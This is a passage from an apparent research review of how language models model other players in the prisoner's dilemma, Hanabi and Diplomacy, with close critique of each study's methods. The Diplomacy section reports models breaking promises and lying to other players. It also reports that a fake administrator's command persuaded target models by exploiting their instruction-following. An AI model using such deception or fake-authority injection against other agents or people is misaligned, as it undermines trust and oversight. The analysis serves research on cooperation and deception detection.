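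The mix of opponents also affects how often a model coordinates. For coordination games, Affonso used programs that always chose the first option, always chose the second, or alternated. A model that never changed its choice would match these three in half the rounds on average, but would match another model with the same fixed choice every time. The reported rates combine different opponents, and Affonso gives no separate result for the alternating program that defeated GPT-4.

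The newer models therefore match the other player at similar rates, but these figures do not show that they coordinate well. It is still unclear whether they would take turns without being prompted to predict first.

### Willingness to cooperate and ability to model

The same 25 models differed enormously in how often they cooperated. Across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

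These rates measure willingness to cooperate, not the ability to model another player. A player may defect after predicting the other's move perfectly, or without making any prediction. For OpenAI's newer small models, a change in what training encourages them to do is a much more likely explanation than the loss of most of their ability to predict others, since they have improved at so much else.

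Affonso also measured how the models responded to the other player's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2% and 1%. Opus's choices clearly depended on what the other player did, but a rule like tit-for-tat produces the same pattern and requires remembering only one move.

Behavior in the last round is somewhat more informative. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini may have cooperated earlier because it expected retaliation if it defected, or it may have been following textbook advice about final rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. It may have seen that defecting was safe and cooperated anyway, or it may not have applied that reasoning. Affonso's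 data are consistent with all of these explanations, and the results for the strongest models come from a single match per game and opponent.

### Does modeling the other player reduce cooperation?

Researchers can use models' written reasoning to study modeling and cooperation together. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language models played against one another and against programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the models knew. Strategies gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they scored.

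The models explained each move before making it, giving nearly 32,000 explanations. Two other language models read a tenth of these and judged whether each one showed the player modeling its opponent. The table shows how often the players cooperated, counting only moves where the two judges agreed about the explanation.

| Model and chance of ending after each round | Cooperation when the explanation modeled the opponent | Cooperation when it did not |
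|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10% | 83% of 198 | 94% of 17 |
| Gemini, 25% | 74% of 57 | 100% of 13 |
| Gemini, 75% | 2% of 44 | 0% of 103 |
| OpenAI, 10% | 86% of 216 | 100% of 27 |
| OpenAI, 25% | 96% of 270 | 100% of 44 |
| OpenAI, 75% | 100% of 1 | 100% of 10 |

Both developers' models cooperated less when they modeled the opponent, except in the 75% tournament. Another tournament, which kept reintroducing a player that moved at random, gave a similar result. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that thinking about the adversary draws attention to possible defection and exploitation.

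Opening moves could produce much of this difference. A player has no history to interpret before the first move, and one inclined to cooperate will usually start by cooperating. The table appears to include these moves. In a match with a 10% chance of ending after each round, about one move in ten is an opening move. At that setting, explanations without modeling made up 8% of Gemini's total and 11% of OpenAI's, so opening moves alone could account for most of them.

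A hostile history might also prompt both modeling and defection, since a player has reason to do both after its opponent defects. But neither Gemini nor OpenAI's models modeled the opponent more often after a defection. From the second round on, Gemini modeled the opponent in 79% of explanations after the opponent had cooperated and 70% after it had defected. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 87% and 85%. Gemini's drop may come from combining tournaments, because defections were common and modeling was rare in the 75% tournament. Even so, these figures don't support the simplest version of the hostile-history explanation.

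Looking only at moves that followed the opponent's defection holds the opponent's last move fixed. In these cases, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they modeled the opponent and never when they did not. Gemini retaliated 97% of the time when it modeled the opponent and 85% when it did not. Modeling is therefore still associated with defection, although earlier moves may have differed.

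Part of the association may come from how the judges defined modeling. One required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, but the other accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "they defected, so I will defect." A model that retaliates will naturally cite the defection as its reason, while one that cooperates after a defection can leave it out. Requiring both judges to agree reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

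Testing whether modeling itself changes cooperation requires varying the modeling independently of the history. The closest available test is in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, which randomly assigned people to play with a GPT-4 that either predicted their move before choosing its own or did not. Predicting first slightly increased mutual cooperation. This experiment used a different model playing with people, so it does not overturn the tournament result, but it counts against the idea that modeling reduces cooperation in general. More plausibly, forecasting makes a model's choices depend more on the predicted move, so it defects more against likely defectors and cooperates more with likely cooperators.

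The 75% tournament shows that a player can do well while barely modeling its opponents. Players scored 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and the other player nothing. The average match lasted 1.33 rounds. Even against an opponent who would punish a single defection forever, always defecting scored about 5.3 points a match and always cooperating scored 4. If each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, always defecting would score about 14 and always cooperating about 30.

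Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2% in this tournament, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and ended with none. Yet Gemini modeled its opponent in only about 30% of the explanations in the table, because the payoffs and the chance of another round were enough to show that defecting would win.

### When the opponent changes strategy

An opponent who changes strategy partway through a match should be a harder test, because a player who relies on the old pattern will be slow to respond. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used such opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare language models with ten people.

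Their paper reports the result inconsistently. According to the introduction, the models adapted more slowly than people, but in the results table the best model recovered in 3.7 rounds on average after a switch and people took 5.4. According to the text, people also cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives cooperation rates of 62% for people and 67% for the model. With so few participants and these discrepancies, the study cannot establish who adapts faster.

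The measure is also a problem. Singh and colleagues count the rounds a player needs to recover after the switch, and describe recovery partly as a return to earlier levels of cooperation. If the opponent has begun to defect every time, returning to cooperation is a mistake. And a player who follows tit-for-tat adjusts within one round of any switch, without recognizing that the opponent's strategy has changed. Asking the player to forecast the opponent's next move after each round would show whether the player had noticed the change.

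### Estimated depth in competitive and cooperative games

*LLM Strategic Reasoning*, by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, comes closer to a direct comparison. It estimates how deeply 22 models reasoned in 13 games, including three competitive, three cooperative and three mixed-motive ones. Each model made 30 separate choices in each game, with no history to learn from.

The researchers inferred depth from the models' choices rather than asking them for forecasts. They used a version of the cognitive hierarchy in which level-0 players choose at random. A player at level k chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γkU), where U is the action's expected payoff and γ sets how consistently players choose the better action. Levels vary around an average, τ, and the reported depth is the value of τ that best fits the model's choices. The table shows the estimates for five models in the basic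 version of each type of game.

| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1.33 |

Of the 16 models in the study's main results, seven had a greater estimated depth in the basic competitive game and nine in the basic cooperative one. When the estimates are averaged over all three versions of each type, 11 models had a greater depth in competition and five in cooperation. Yet the overall average is slightly higher for cooperation, at 1.5 against 1.4, because a few models had much higher estimates there. The estimates therefore show no consistent advantage for competition.

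They are also a doubtful measure of how well a model understands a partner. In the cooperative game, both players earn 8 if both take a risky option and 5 if both take a safe one. If they choose differently, the risk-taker gets nothing and the other earns 7. The risky option is better only for a player who is more than 5/6 sure that the partner will take it too. A level-1 player expects a random partner, so the risky option is worth 4 on average and the safe one 6. Deeper players expect partners who favor the safe option, so the safe option looks even better to them. By these equations, a model that correctly expected its partner to take the risky option and did the same would appear to be a shallow reasoner.

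The prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem, because every level above 0 favors defection. A low estimate may come more from a tendency to cooperate than from shallow reasoning, so the drop in o1's estimate from 4.74 to 0.14 need not mean that it stopped modeling the other player.

Jia and colleagues also read the reasoning of three leading models. In competitive games, o1 nearly always looked for the option whose worst outcome was least bad. This rule can work very well against a rival, but a player can follow it without predicting what the rival will do. DeepSeek-R1 usually started from the other player's likely choice and responded to it, which is much closer to opponent modeling. In the basic competitive game, o1 had the highest estimated depth of the 16 models and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest.

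## Hanabi: inferring what a partner means by a hint

In the coordination games above, partners could communicate only through their choices. In the card game Hanabi, players can also give each other limited hints about cards that the holder cannot see. Players share a score, so nobody gains by deceiving a partner, and a player who works out why a partner gave a hint learns more than its literal content.

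Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. Players hold four or five cards facing outward, so each player can see every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If the card played does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third. To give a hint, a player uses one of the team's eight tokens, names a color or a number, and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Discarding a card restores one token. When the deck runs out, each player gets a final turn.

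### What one hint conveys

Suppose the red stack stands at 1 and Bob can see no other red cards. Alice points to one card in his hand and tells him it is red. Nine red cards are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played next, so if Bob goes by the literal content of the hint alone, the card is playable with probability 2/9, or 22%, which is too low to justify playing it.

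But Alice chose to spend a token on this card now. Suppose Bob thinks she would give this hint 90% of the time if the card were a 2, and 10% of the time if it were any other red card. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a 2 rises to (2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1), or 72%. Bob's inference about Alice's intention is first-order theory of mind.

Now suppose the card is the red 5, and Alice only wants to stop Bob from discarding it. If she tells him it is red, she should expect him to think it is a 2 and play it, and the team would then lose a life and its only red 5. She should tell him the number instead, because Bob can see that no stack is ready for a 5. Alice needs second-order theory of mind to anticipate how Bob will interpret her hint.

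People gain a lot from such inferences. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analyzed 425 two-player games from a public website. They computed each played card's probability of failure from literal information alone, and the plays failed 26 percentage points less often than those probabilities predicted. Always choosing the card that was safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the players' actual choices failed 5.3% of the time.

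The partner's choice of hints matters too. Fukushima and colleagues also examined games between people and three older programs. Judged only by what the hints literally said, the cards people played were about equally risky with all three. Yet 34.4% of people's plays failed with a program that ignored intentions when choosing hints, compared with as few as 14.4% with one that chose hints to prompt a particular action.

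### Conventions as a substitute for modeling

Bob's 72% depended on an estimate of how Alice chooses her hints. If they had agreed beforehand that a color hint means "play this card", he would not have needed that estimate. Such a convention gives a move a meaning beyond its literal content. Partners can follow it without modeling each other, as with "always action 1" in the earlier example.

Many skilled human players rely on conventions. The community behind the website games publishes a system of them and teaches it to newcomers, so these players may often be applying a rule rather than working out what a particular partner intends. Specialist programs rely on conventions even more. They learn by self-play, in which copies of one program fill every seat, and some average about 24 points with two players. Many do much worse in cross-play, with partners they did not train with, because the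 new partners don't understand the conventions that the programs developed in self-play.

A high score does not require heavy use of implied meaning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared the human games with those of a specialist program. The program averaged 24.16 points and the humans only 18.52, but people's plays beat the literal prediction by 26 percentage points, compared with 22 for the program's. The human advantage was concentrated in hints that point to one card to convey something about another, which the program had barely learned to use.

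### How well language models play

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with copies of the same model in every seat. Each model played ten games at each team size. The researchers used three scaffolds, named after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- Watson describes the current state of the game, including what hints have directly established about each card.
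- Sherlock adds a list of the colors and numbers each card could still be, which the game software works out from past hints. It also gives strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
- Mycroft removes this help. The model must work out what each player knows and write notes for its own next turn.

Reasoning models, which think at length before answering, generally scored above 13 even with Watson, while most others scored below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18 with Sherlock. Experienced people score about 18 to 23 and the best specialist programs more than 23, by the researchers' figures. The best models reached roughly the 25th percentile of 80,699 games people logged on a hobby site.

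Using Mycroft, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. These mixed teams scored about 1.7 points more than teams of o4-mini alone, which averaged 11.3. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9. Grok-3-mini held 32% of the seats on average across the four team sizes, so a simple weighted average would predict a gain of about 1.2 points. The result is encouraging because specialist programs often score worse with unfamiliar partners, and nothing here suggests that these two models did.

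The result comes from only one pair of models, and the stronger one may have helped mainly by making fewer mistakes on its own turns. The models may also have learned the same conventions from human writing about Hanabi. The result shows that their play was compatible, but not that either modeled the other well.

### One model, two very different scores

In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games. An earlier benchmark, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported 6.0 for the same model and number of players. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that R1 could barely cooperate.

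The low score is out of line even with R1's other SPIN-Bench averages, which were 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0 with three, four and five players. A few early defeats could explain it, and Ramesh and colleagues criticize the benchmark for not reporting the number of games. The handling of invalid answers may also have contributed, because Yao and colleagues counted a loss after a model had used up ten retries for illegal moves. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, so a low score can reflect formatting errors rather than poor cooperation. They recommend software that keeps asking or resumes the game from the last valid move.

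The wording of the prompt is a less likely explanation. When Ramesh and colleagues tested Grok-3-mini, it scored 14.5 with SPIN-Bench's prompt and 12.2 with the Watson prompt. The model played a single five-player deal ten times with each prompt.

In the same tests, supplying deductions did not automatically help. SPIN-Bench's prompt also lists what each card could be, and removing that list raised Grok-3-mini's score from 14.5 to 15.4. The model scored 16.1 with the Sherlock prompt, which restores the list and includes instructions to calculate with it. Differences this small on one deal may be chance, but the model evidently got little from the list until it had instructions for using it.

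Across the full set of games, switching from Watson to Sherlock raised the scores of Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 2.7 points and o4-mini's by 0.6. It lowered the scores of nearly all the models without extended reasoning, because the longer instructions often confused them and they ran out of lives sooner. How good a partner a model appears to be can therefore depend on how much information it is given.

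### Asking players what they meant

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understood each other's hints. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down what it thought the hinter intended. After the game, another language model compared these statements.

The first-order score measures how closely the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason. The second-order score measures how closely the hinter's prediction matched the recipient's interpretation. If Alice meant "play this" and expected Bob to understand, but Bob thought she meant "save this", both scores would be low.

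All 14 models had higher first-order scores than second-order ones. DeepSeek R1 scored 87 and 68 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 and 21. These scores alone don't show that models understand their partners better than they predict how partners will understand them. In the example above, Bob's mistake lowers Alice's second-order score even if her prediction was reasonable. Some kinds of statement may also be easier for the judge model to match than others.

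Both players are copies of the same model, so they may do well on the first-order score because they share a default reading of hints. If every copy assumes that a hint means "play this card", the recipient can match the hinter's reason without considering the situation. Using a different model as the recipient would make the test harder.

### What a correlation across 14 models can show

Game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner accurately matters more for cooperation than predicting the partner's interpretation.

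Fourteen models are too few to establish that difference. The standard 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.92, and for the second from about 0.07 to 0.85. The models are not independent samples either, since several come from the same family.

The correlation may also reflect general ability. A stronger model is likely to be better at following the rules and tracking cards, and to write explanations that match more closely, so its game score and theory-of-mind scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. Six models scored between 3 and 7 points on a 100-point scale and eight scored between about 20 and 30, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between these two groups.

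Individual models can depart sharply from the trend. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82 on first-order theory of mind and 70 on second-order, but only 7 in the game. Qwen3-30B scored lower on both theory-of-mind measures, at 73 and 54, but scored 20 in the game. The judge's theory-of-mind scores don't explain why Llama did worse in the game.

A better test would compare hints within a single model's games. If hints the recipient interpreted correctly led to more successful plays than hints it misread, with similar cards and game states, the case for a causal link would be much stronger. Researchers could also replace the recipient's interpretation with the hinter's true reason and measure how much the score improved, much as Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief.

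Scores in this benchmark were low. R1 had the highest average of the 14 models, equivalent to 7.5 points out of 25 in five-player games, but it averaged 13.0 with five players in SPIN-Bench. These correlations therefore come from play far worse than some of the same models can achieve with another set-up.

### Where the points are lost

A bad play in Hanabi can have several causes, and each calls for a different test.

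| Failure | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Card tracking | The player misjudges what a card could be | Supply the remaining possibilities |
| Memory | The player loses information from earlier turns | Supply an accurate record |
| Convention | Partners read the same hint by different rules | Give both the same rules |
| Modeling | The player misjudges what a partner knows, intends or will infer | Ask for forecasts after supplying all of the above |

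Ramesh and colleagues' scaffolds approximate the first two tests. Models scored lower under Mycroft, where they had to keep their own notes, than under Sherlock. The drop ranged from 1.2 points for o3 to 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model also checked two models' notes against the game software's record. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rated the accuracy of their deductions at 0.33 for o4-mini and 0.57 for Grok-3-mini.

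So tracking and memory account for some of the lost points, but not all. Even with the deductions supplied, the best models remained at least five points behind the best specialist programs. That remaining gap includes mistakes in probability, poor decisions about when to discard, and the specialists' advantage of a private code, as well as any poor modeling.

Some errors have nothing to do with the partner. One model played a green 5 on a green stack that stood at 2, reasoning that this would add three points. Other errors are clearly failures to model the partner. At the start of one game, Qwen3-4B's partner held two playable 1s. Qwen rejected a hint about them as redundant because the partner "already know[s] that from their own hand." Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own, so Qwen had attributed its own view of the cards to a partner who could not see them.

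Asking explicitly about intentions does not reliably fix the problem. Ramesh and colleagues tried a more elaborate scaffold in which a separate copy of the model inferred teammates' intentions from their past moves. In two-player games, one run scored 23 but a few scored below 10, and they removed that copy from the two-player version.

Tracking and modeling overlap, because keeping track of what a partner knows is part of modeling the partner. Still, it helps to distinguish a player that cannot work out which cards a hint rules out from one that can do this for its own cards but forgets that its partner sees a different hand.

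### Newer models and missing conventions

Nobody appears to have published scores on the full game for the strongest models of late 2026. The figure of 15 to 18 points comes from models released in 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and probably understates what current models can do.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a reduced version of Hanabi. Most failures happened because the players assumed different conventions. In a typical case, the recipient assumed that every card a hint points to is meant to be played eventually, but the hinter wasn't following that rule.

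A simpler game isolates the problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She can switch on a light for free or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Each can also decline to take part, for a small reward. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob always guesses, and Alice thinks he will read the light as she intends with probability q, she expects signaling to earn 10q − 10(1 − q) points. This exceeds 5 only if q is above 75%.

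With no agreed code, Alice has little reason to be that confident. Many models used the light anyway, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice noted that neither code was more natural, then used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that "dog" was the natural reading. Gemini did well with its own copies because it chose the same code consistently, so this is another good self-play score achieved without good modeling.

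Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to only about 5%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. More capable models were not reliably better. Greater reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

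The paper does not distinguish weak theory of mind from failure to notice that no convention exists. The two are closely related in this game, because Alice's mistake is being too confident about how Bob will read her signal. A short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions was enough to make the models consistently remove the wall, but in other games the same instruction made them too cautious to form useful conventions as they played.

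Models did much better in another of the games, where a player can identify the right card through ordinary human inferences, such as assuming that an unfamiliar label refers to the item that has no label yet. In that game, the models matched human players and used the same strategies. They can evidently infer more than a message literally says, but they are poor at judging when a partner will make the same inferences.

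Results also vary widely between current models. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of three copies of the same model in puzzles where the players have different senses and must work out how to share information. With only weak guidance about communication, success ranged from 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash. This range makes it hard to defend a general claim that language models can or cannot cooperate, though the scores are not from Hanabi.

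### Training on a cooperative game

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, the small model whose reasoning had assumed that its partner could see their own cards. They first trained it to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its Sherlock score by only about one point. The model learned to point out playable 1s early. In an opening like the one it had misjudged, it gave the right hint but wrote that the hint would point to one card, when it actually pointed to two.

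Reinforcement learning worked much better. Ramesh and colleagues started again from the original model and rewarded it for choosing moves that o3 had rated highly. They report that its score on deals it had not seen in training rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft.

Training also helped on other tasks. In a group guessing game, ten copies of the model each name a number, and the total must match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, the trained model won 73% and 71.5%, up from 61% and 60.5% before training. On questions about the order of events in very long texts, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. On competition mathematics, with ten attempts per problem, the success rate stayed at 73.3%.

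This is evidence that training on cooperative material, and not only on competitive material, can build ability that carries over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that such training improves how a model models other players, because the training rewarded good moves rather than accurate interpretations of hints, and nobody tested how well the model predicted its partners before and after. The guessing game rewards allowing for the others' adjustments, since ten players who all correct fully for the same error will overshoot. But a model could also improve at the game by making smaller changes or following instructions more consistently, without estimating what anyone else will do.

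The experiment also had no comparison model with the same amount of training on a competitive game. Self-play in zero-sum games can also improve performance on other tasks, so although the gains show that cooperative training works, they don't show that it works better than competitive training.

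## Diplomacy: alliances, promises and betrayal

In Hanabi, a partner who gives a misleading hint has made a mistake, but in Diplomacy an ally may mislead on purpose. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 provinces called supply centers. Each center can support one army or fleet, and a player wins by holding 18 centers.

Each turn starts with talks, mostly in private, where players can make any promise and are not bound by it. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighboring province, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. Players therefore need allies to make progress, even though each wants to win alone.

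### Predicting an ally who is also a rival

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a negotiation between England, which has a fleet in Norway, and Germany, which has one in the neighboring Skagerrak. England offers to support a German move into Sweden. Suppose a Russian fleet is defending Sweden, and England secretly wants to send its own fleet north to the Barents Sea, leaving Norway empty.

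| | Germany moves to Sweden | Germany moves to Norway |
|---|---|---|
| England stays and supports the move to Sweden | Germany takes Sweden from Russia | Germany's attack fails |
| England leaves for the Barents Sea | Germany's attack fails | Germany takes Norway from England |

If Germany believes the offer, its best move is to Sweden. If it suspects that England will leave, its best move is to Norway. England can therefore leave safely only if Germany trusts it to stay. England needs first-order theory of mind to judge what Germany intends, and second-order theory of mind to judge whether Germany believes the promise. Germany may still attack Norway out of distrust, even if it would have preferred the alliance.

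The German fleet belongs to a partner in one column and to a rival in the other. Players in Diplomacy have reasons to both cooperate and compete throughout the game, so playing it well doesn't show that competition in particular brings out a language model's ability to model other players.

### Cicero: strategy or communication

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, was the first program to play the full game at a human level. It paired a language model with a planner trained on tens of thousands of human games. The planner predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation. It then refined these predictions by assuming that players look for good moves but stay close to how humans usually play, and chose Cicero's orders in response. The language model wrote messages to fit the moves Cicero planned for itself and expected from the recipient. In an online league, Cicero scored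 more than twice the human average.

Wongkamjan and Gu's team asked whether these wins came from strategy or from communication. In 24 new games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. But it also finished with more supply centers on average than people did, whichever power it played.

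Cicero's messages did little to improve its results. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best kind of message added only 0.2 more supply centers than random messages copied from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers.

The researchers also had people record their planned orders before each round of talks to see when a message changed a plan. People adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions that departed from their plans and 21.1% of such suggestions from other people.

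Cicero evidently won more by strategy than by persuasion, but its strategy still depended on predicting other players' orders. It may have been good at predicting people but poor at changing their minds. The study did not score its predictions. Even if it had, the scores would be weak evidence about ordinary language models, because a purpose-built planner made the predictions.

People were not good at judging sincerity either. They labeled their own lies as they sent them and marked incoming messages they suspected. Of 2,276 messages between people, 45 were lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, five of which were lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies.

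### Offers that are too good to be true

Cicero's planner can also help judge an ally's sincerity, because it can estimate how well each player will do after any combination of orders. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to detect deceptive proposals. In one of its examples, Italy promises France that it will attack Munich. France believes the promise, leaves Burgundy exposed and loses it to Germany.

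The method compares what would happen if each player kept or broke the agreement. It computes three quantities:

- Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting the proposal, if the proposer keeps its word.
- Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the proposer breaks its word.
- Edge is what the proposer gains when it breaks its word and the recipient has accepted, compared with the recipient following its original plan.

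In an invented example, France expects a score of 0.25 from its own plan. Accepting Italy's proposal would give it an expected 0.30 if Italy keeps its word and 0.15 if Italy doesn't. The bait is 0.05 (0.30 − 0.25) and the switch is 0.15 (0.30 − 0.15). If Italy plans to break its word, France's acceptance raises Italy's expected score from 0.20 to 0.26, so the edge is 0.06. All three are positive, so France has reason to be suspicious.

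A small neural network combined these values with the wording of the message. On 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. This figure, its precision, does not measure how many of the lies it caught, but it is much higher than that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that flagged nearly half of all messages when asked directly. A detector that flags half of this test set has a precision of at most 16%.

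Llama also received Cicero's prediction of what the sender would actually do, but still could not identify which promises were suspicious when given both. The successful method makes that comparison explicit by using Cicero's planner, rather than a language model, to assess the incentives, namely what the sender would gain from betrayal and whether the offer would tempt the recipient.

### Ordinary language models as players

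*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a scaffold that lets language models play the full game without special training. The scaffold describes the board in text and lists legal moves, nearby enemies and the closest centers to capture. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

In the main benchmark, each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of talks, and games ended by the game year 1925. The score adds up years survived and supply centers held, with a bonus for winning early. Among the 12 models in the score table (the researchers count 13), OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, at 41.2, and Gemma 3 12B had the lowest, at 29.4.

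These scores broadly followed the models' general ability, and they depend on more than modeling other players. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and many models wasted turns by leaving their units where they were. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand constant attack, without adding information about what rivals would do, Devstral-Small went from winning three of ten games as France to winning nine.

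Training can raise scores for similarly mundane reasons. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs that trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy with rewards for gaining centers and a small reward for each message. One run improved and the other stalled. The earliest clear difference was that the model in the successful run learned to use the command that ends a phase. It also adopted imperial role-play and sent more duplicate messages, which earned the message reward without adding information. The researchers did not test whether the model became better at predicting other players, so the run is not evidence that competitive training builds that ability.

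### Promises and persuasion

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability by having GPT-4o identify France's promises and check them against its next orders. Across eight games per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 about 51%. The four models tested broke 10–30% of promises to stay neutral, but 60–78% of promises to join an attack or support another unit.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, which weaker models did much of the time. Support requires a precise order that matches the other player's move, and models often got these orders wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the figures include mistakes as well as deliberate betrayals. The standard prompt also included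 the instruction to "expand aggressively", which makes it harder to know how much of the betrayal was the models' own choice.

The most suggestive evidence of opponent modeling comes from two games played by Kimi-K2. Playing France against Devstral-Small's Italy, it issued an ultimatum, got what it asked for and invaded anyway. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople from a defensible position and later shared intelligence with its conqueror. Duffy and colleagues infer that Kimi-K2 adapts to an opponent's strength. But the powers and positions differed between the games, and o3 made aggressive demands, so Kimi-K2 may simply give in to threats from any opponent.

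The relationship ratings are closer to a direct measure of how well models understand other players. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model rated a relationship the same way the other power did in 60–70% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick rated relationships more warmly than the other side did about 40% of the time. A mismatch could mean that a model misjudged the other player. But the scaffold asked each model for its own stance, not its estimate of the other player's, so a traitor that understands the situation may also rate a trusting ally as an enemy.

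To study persuasion, the researchers replayed one critical position many times. Every power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the tested model had one round of talks to improve its standing. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command in 31%. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, and the prompt told the tested model which persuasion method to use. A fake command exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, and the sender does not need to know what the target wants.

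Replaying positions could still be a good test of modeling. If Italy attacks in 72 of 120 replays, the chance of an attack is 60%, give or take a few percentage points. Researchers could compare a model's forecast with that figure, much as the hide-and-seek experiments compared forecasts with a program's true probabilities. Duffy and colleagues instead used the replays to test prompts and persuasion.

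### With and without negotiation

Talks should help models coordinate if they understand their allies well, but the results are mixed. Duffy and colleagues found that o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without talks but only 0.65 with them. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi-K2 might also have benefited from being able to send threats.

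SPIN-Bench, whose Hanabi scores appeared earlier, ran Diplomacy both ways, apparently with one game per condition. The table shows final supply center counts when the tested model played Russia and three other models shared the remaining powers.

| Model | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
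| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

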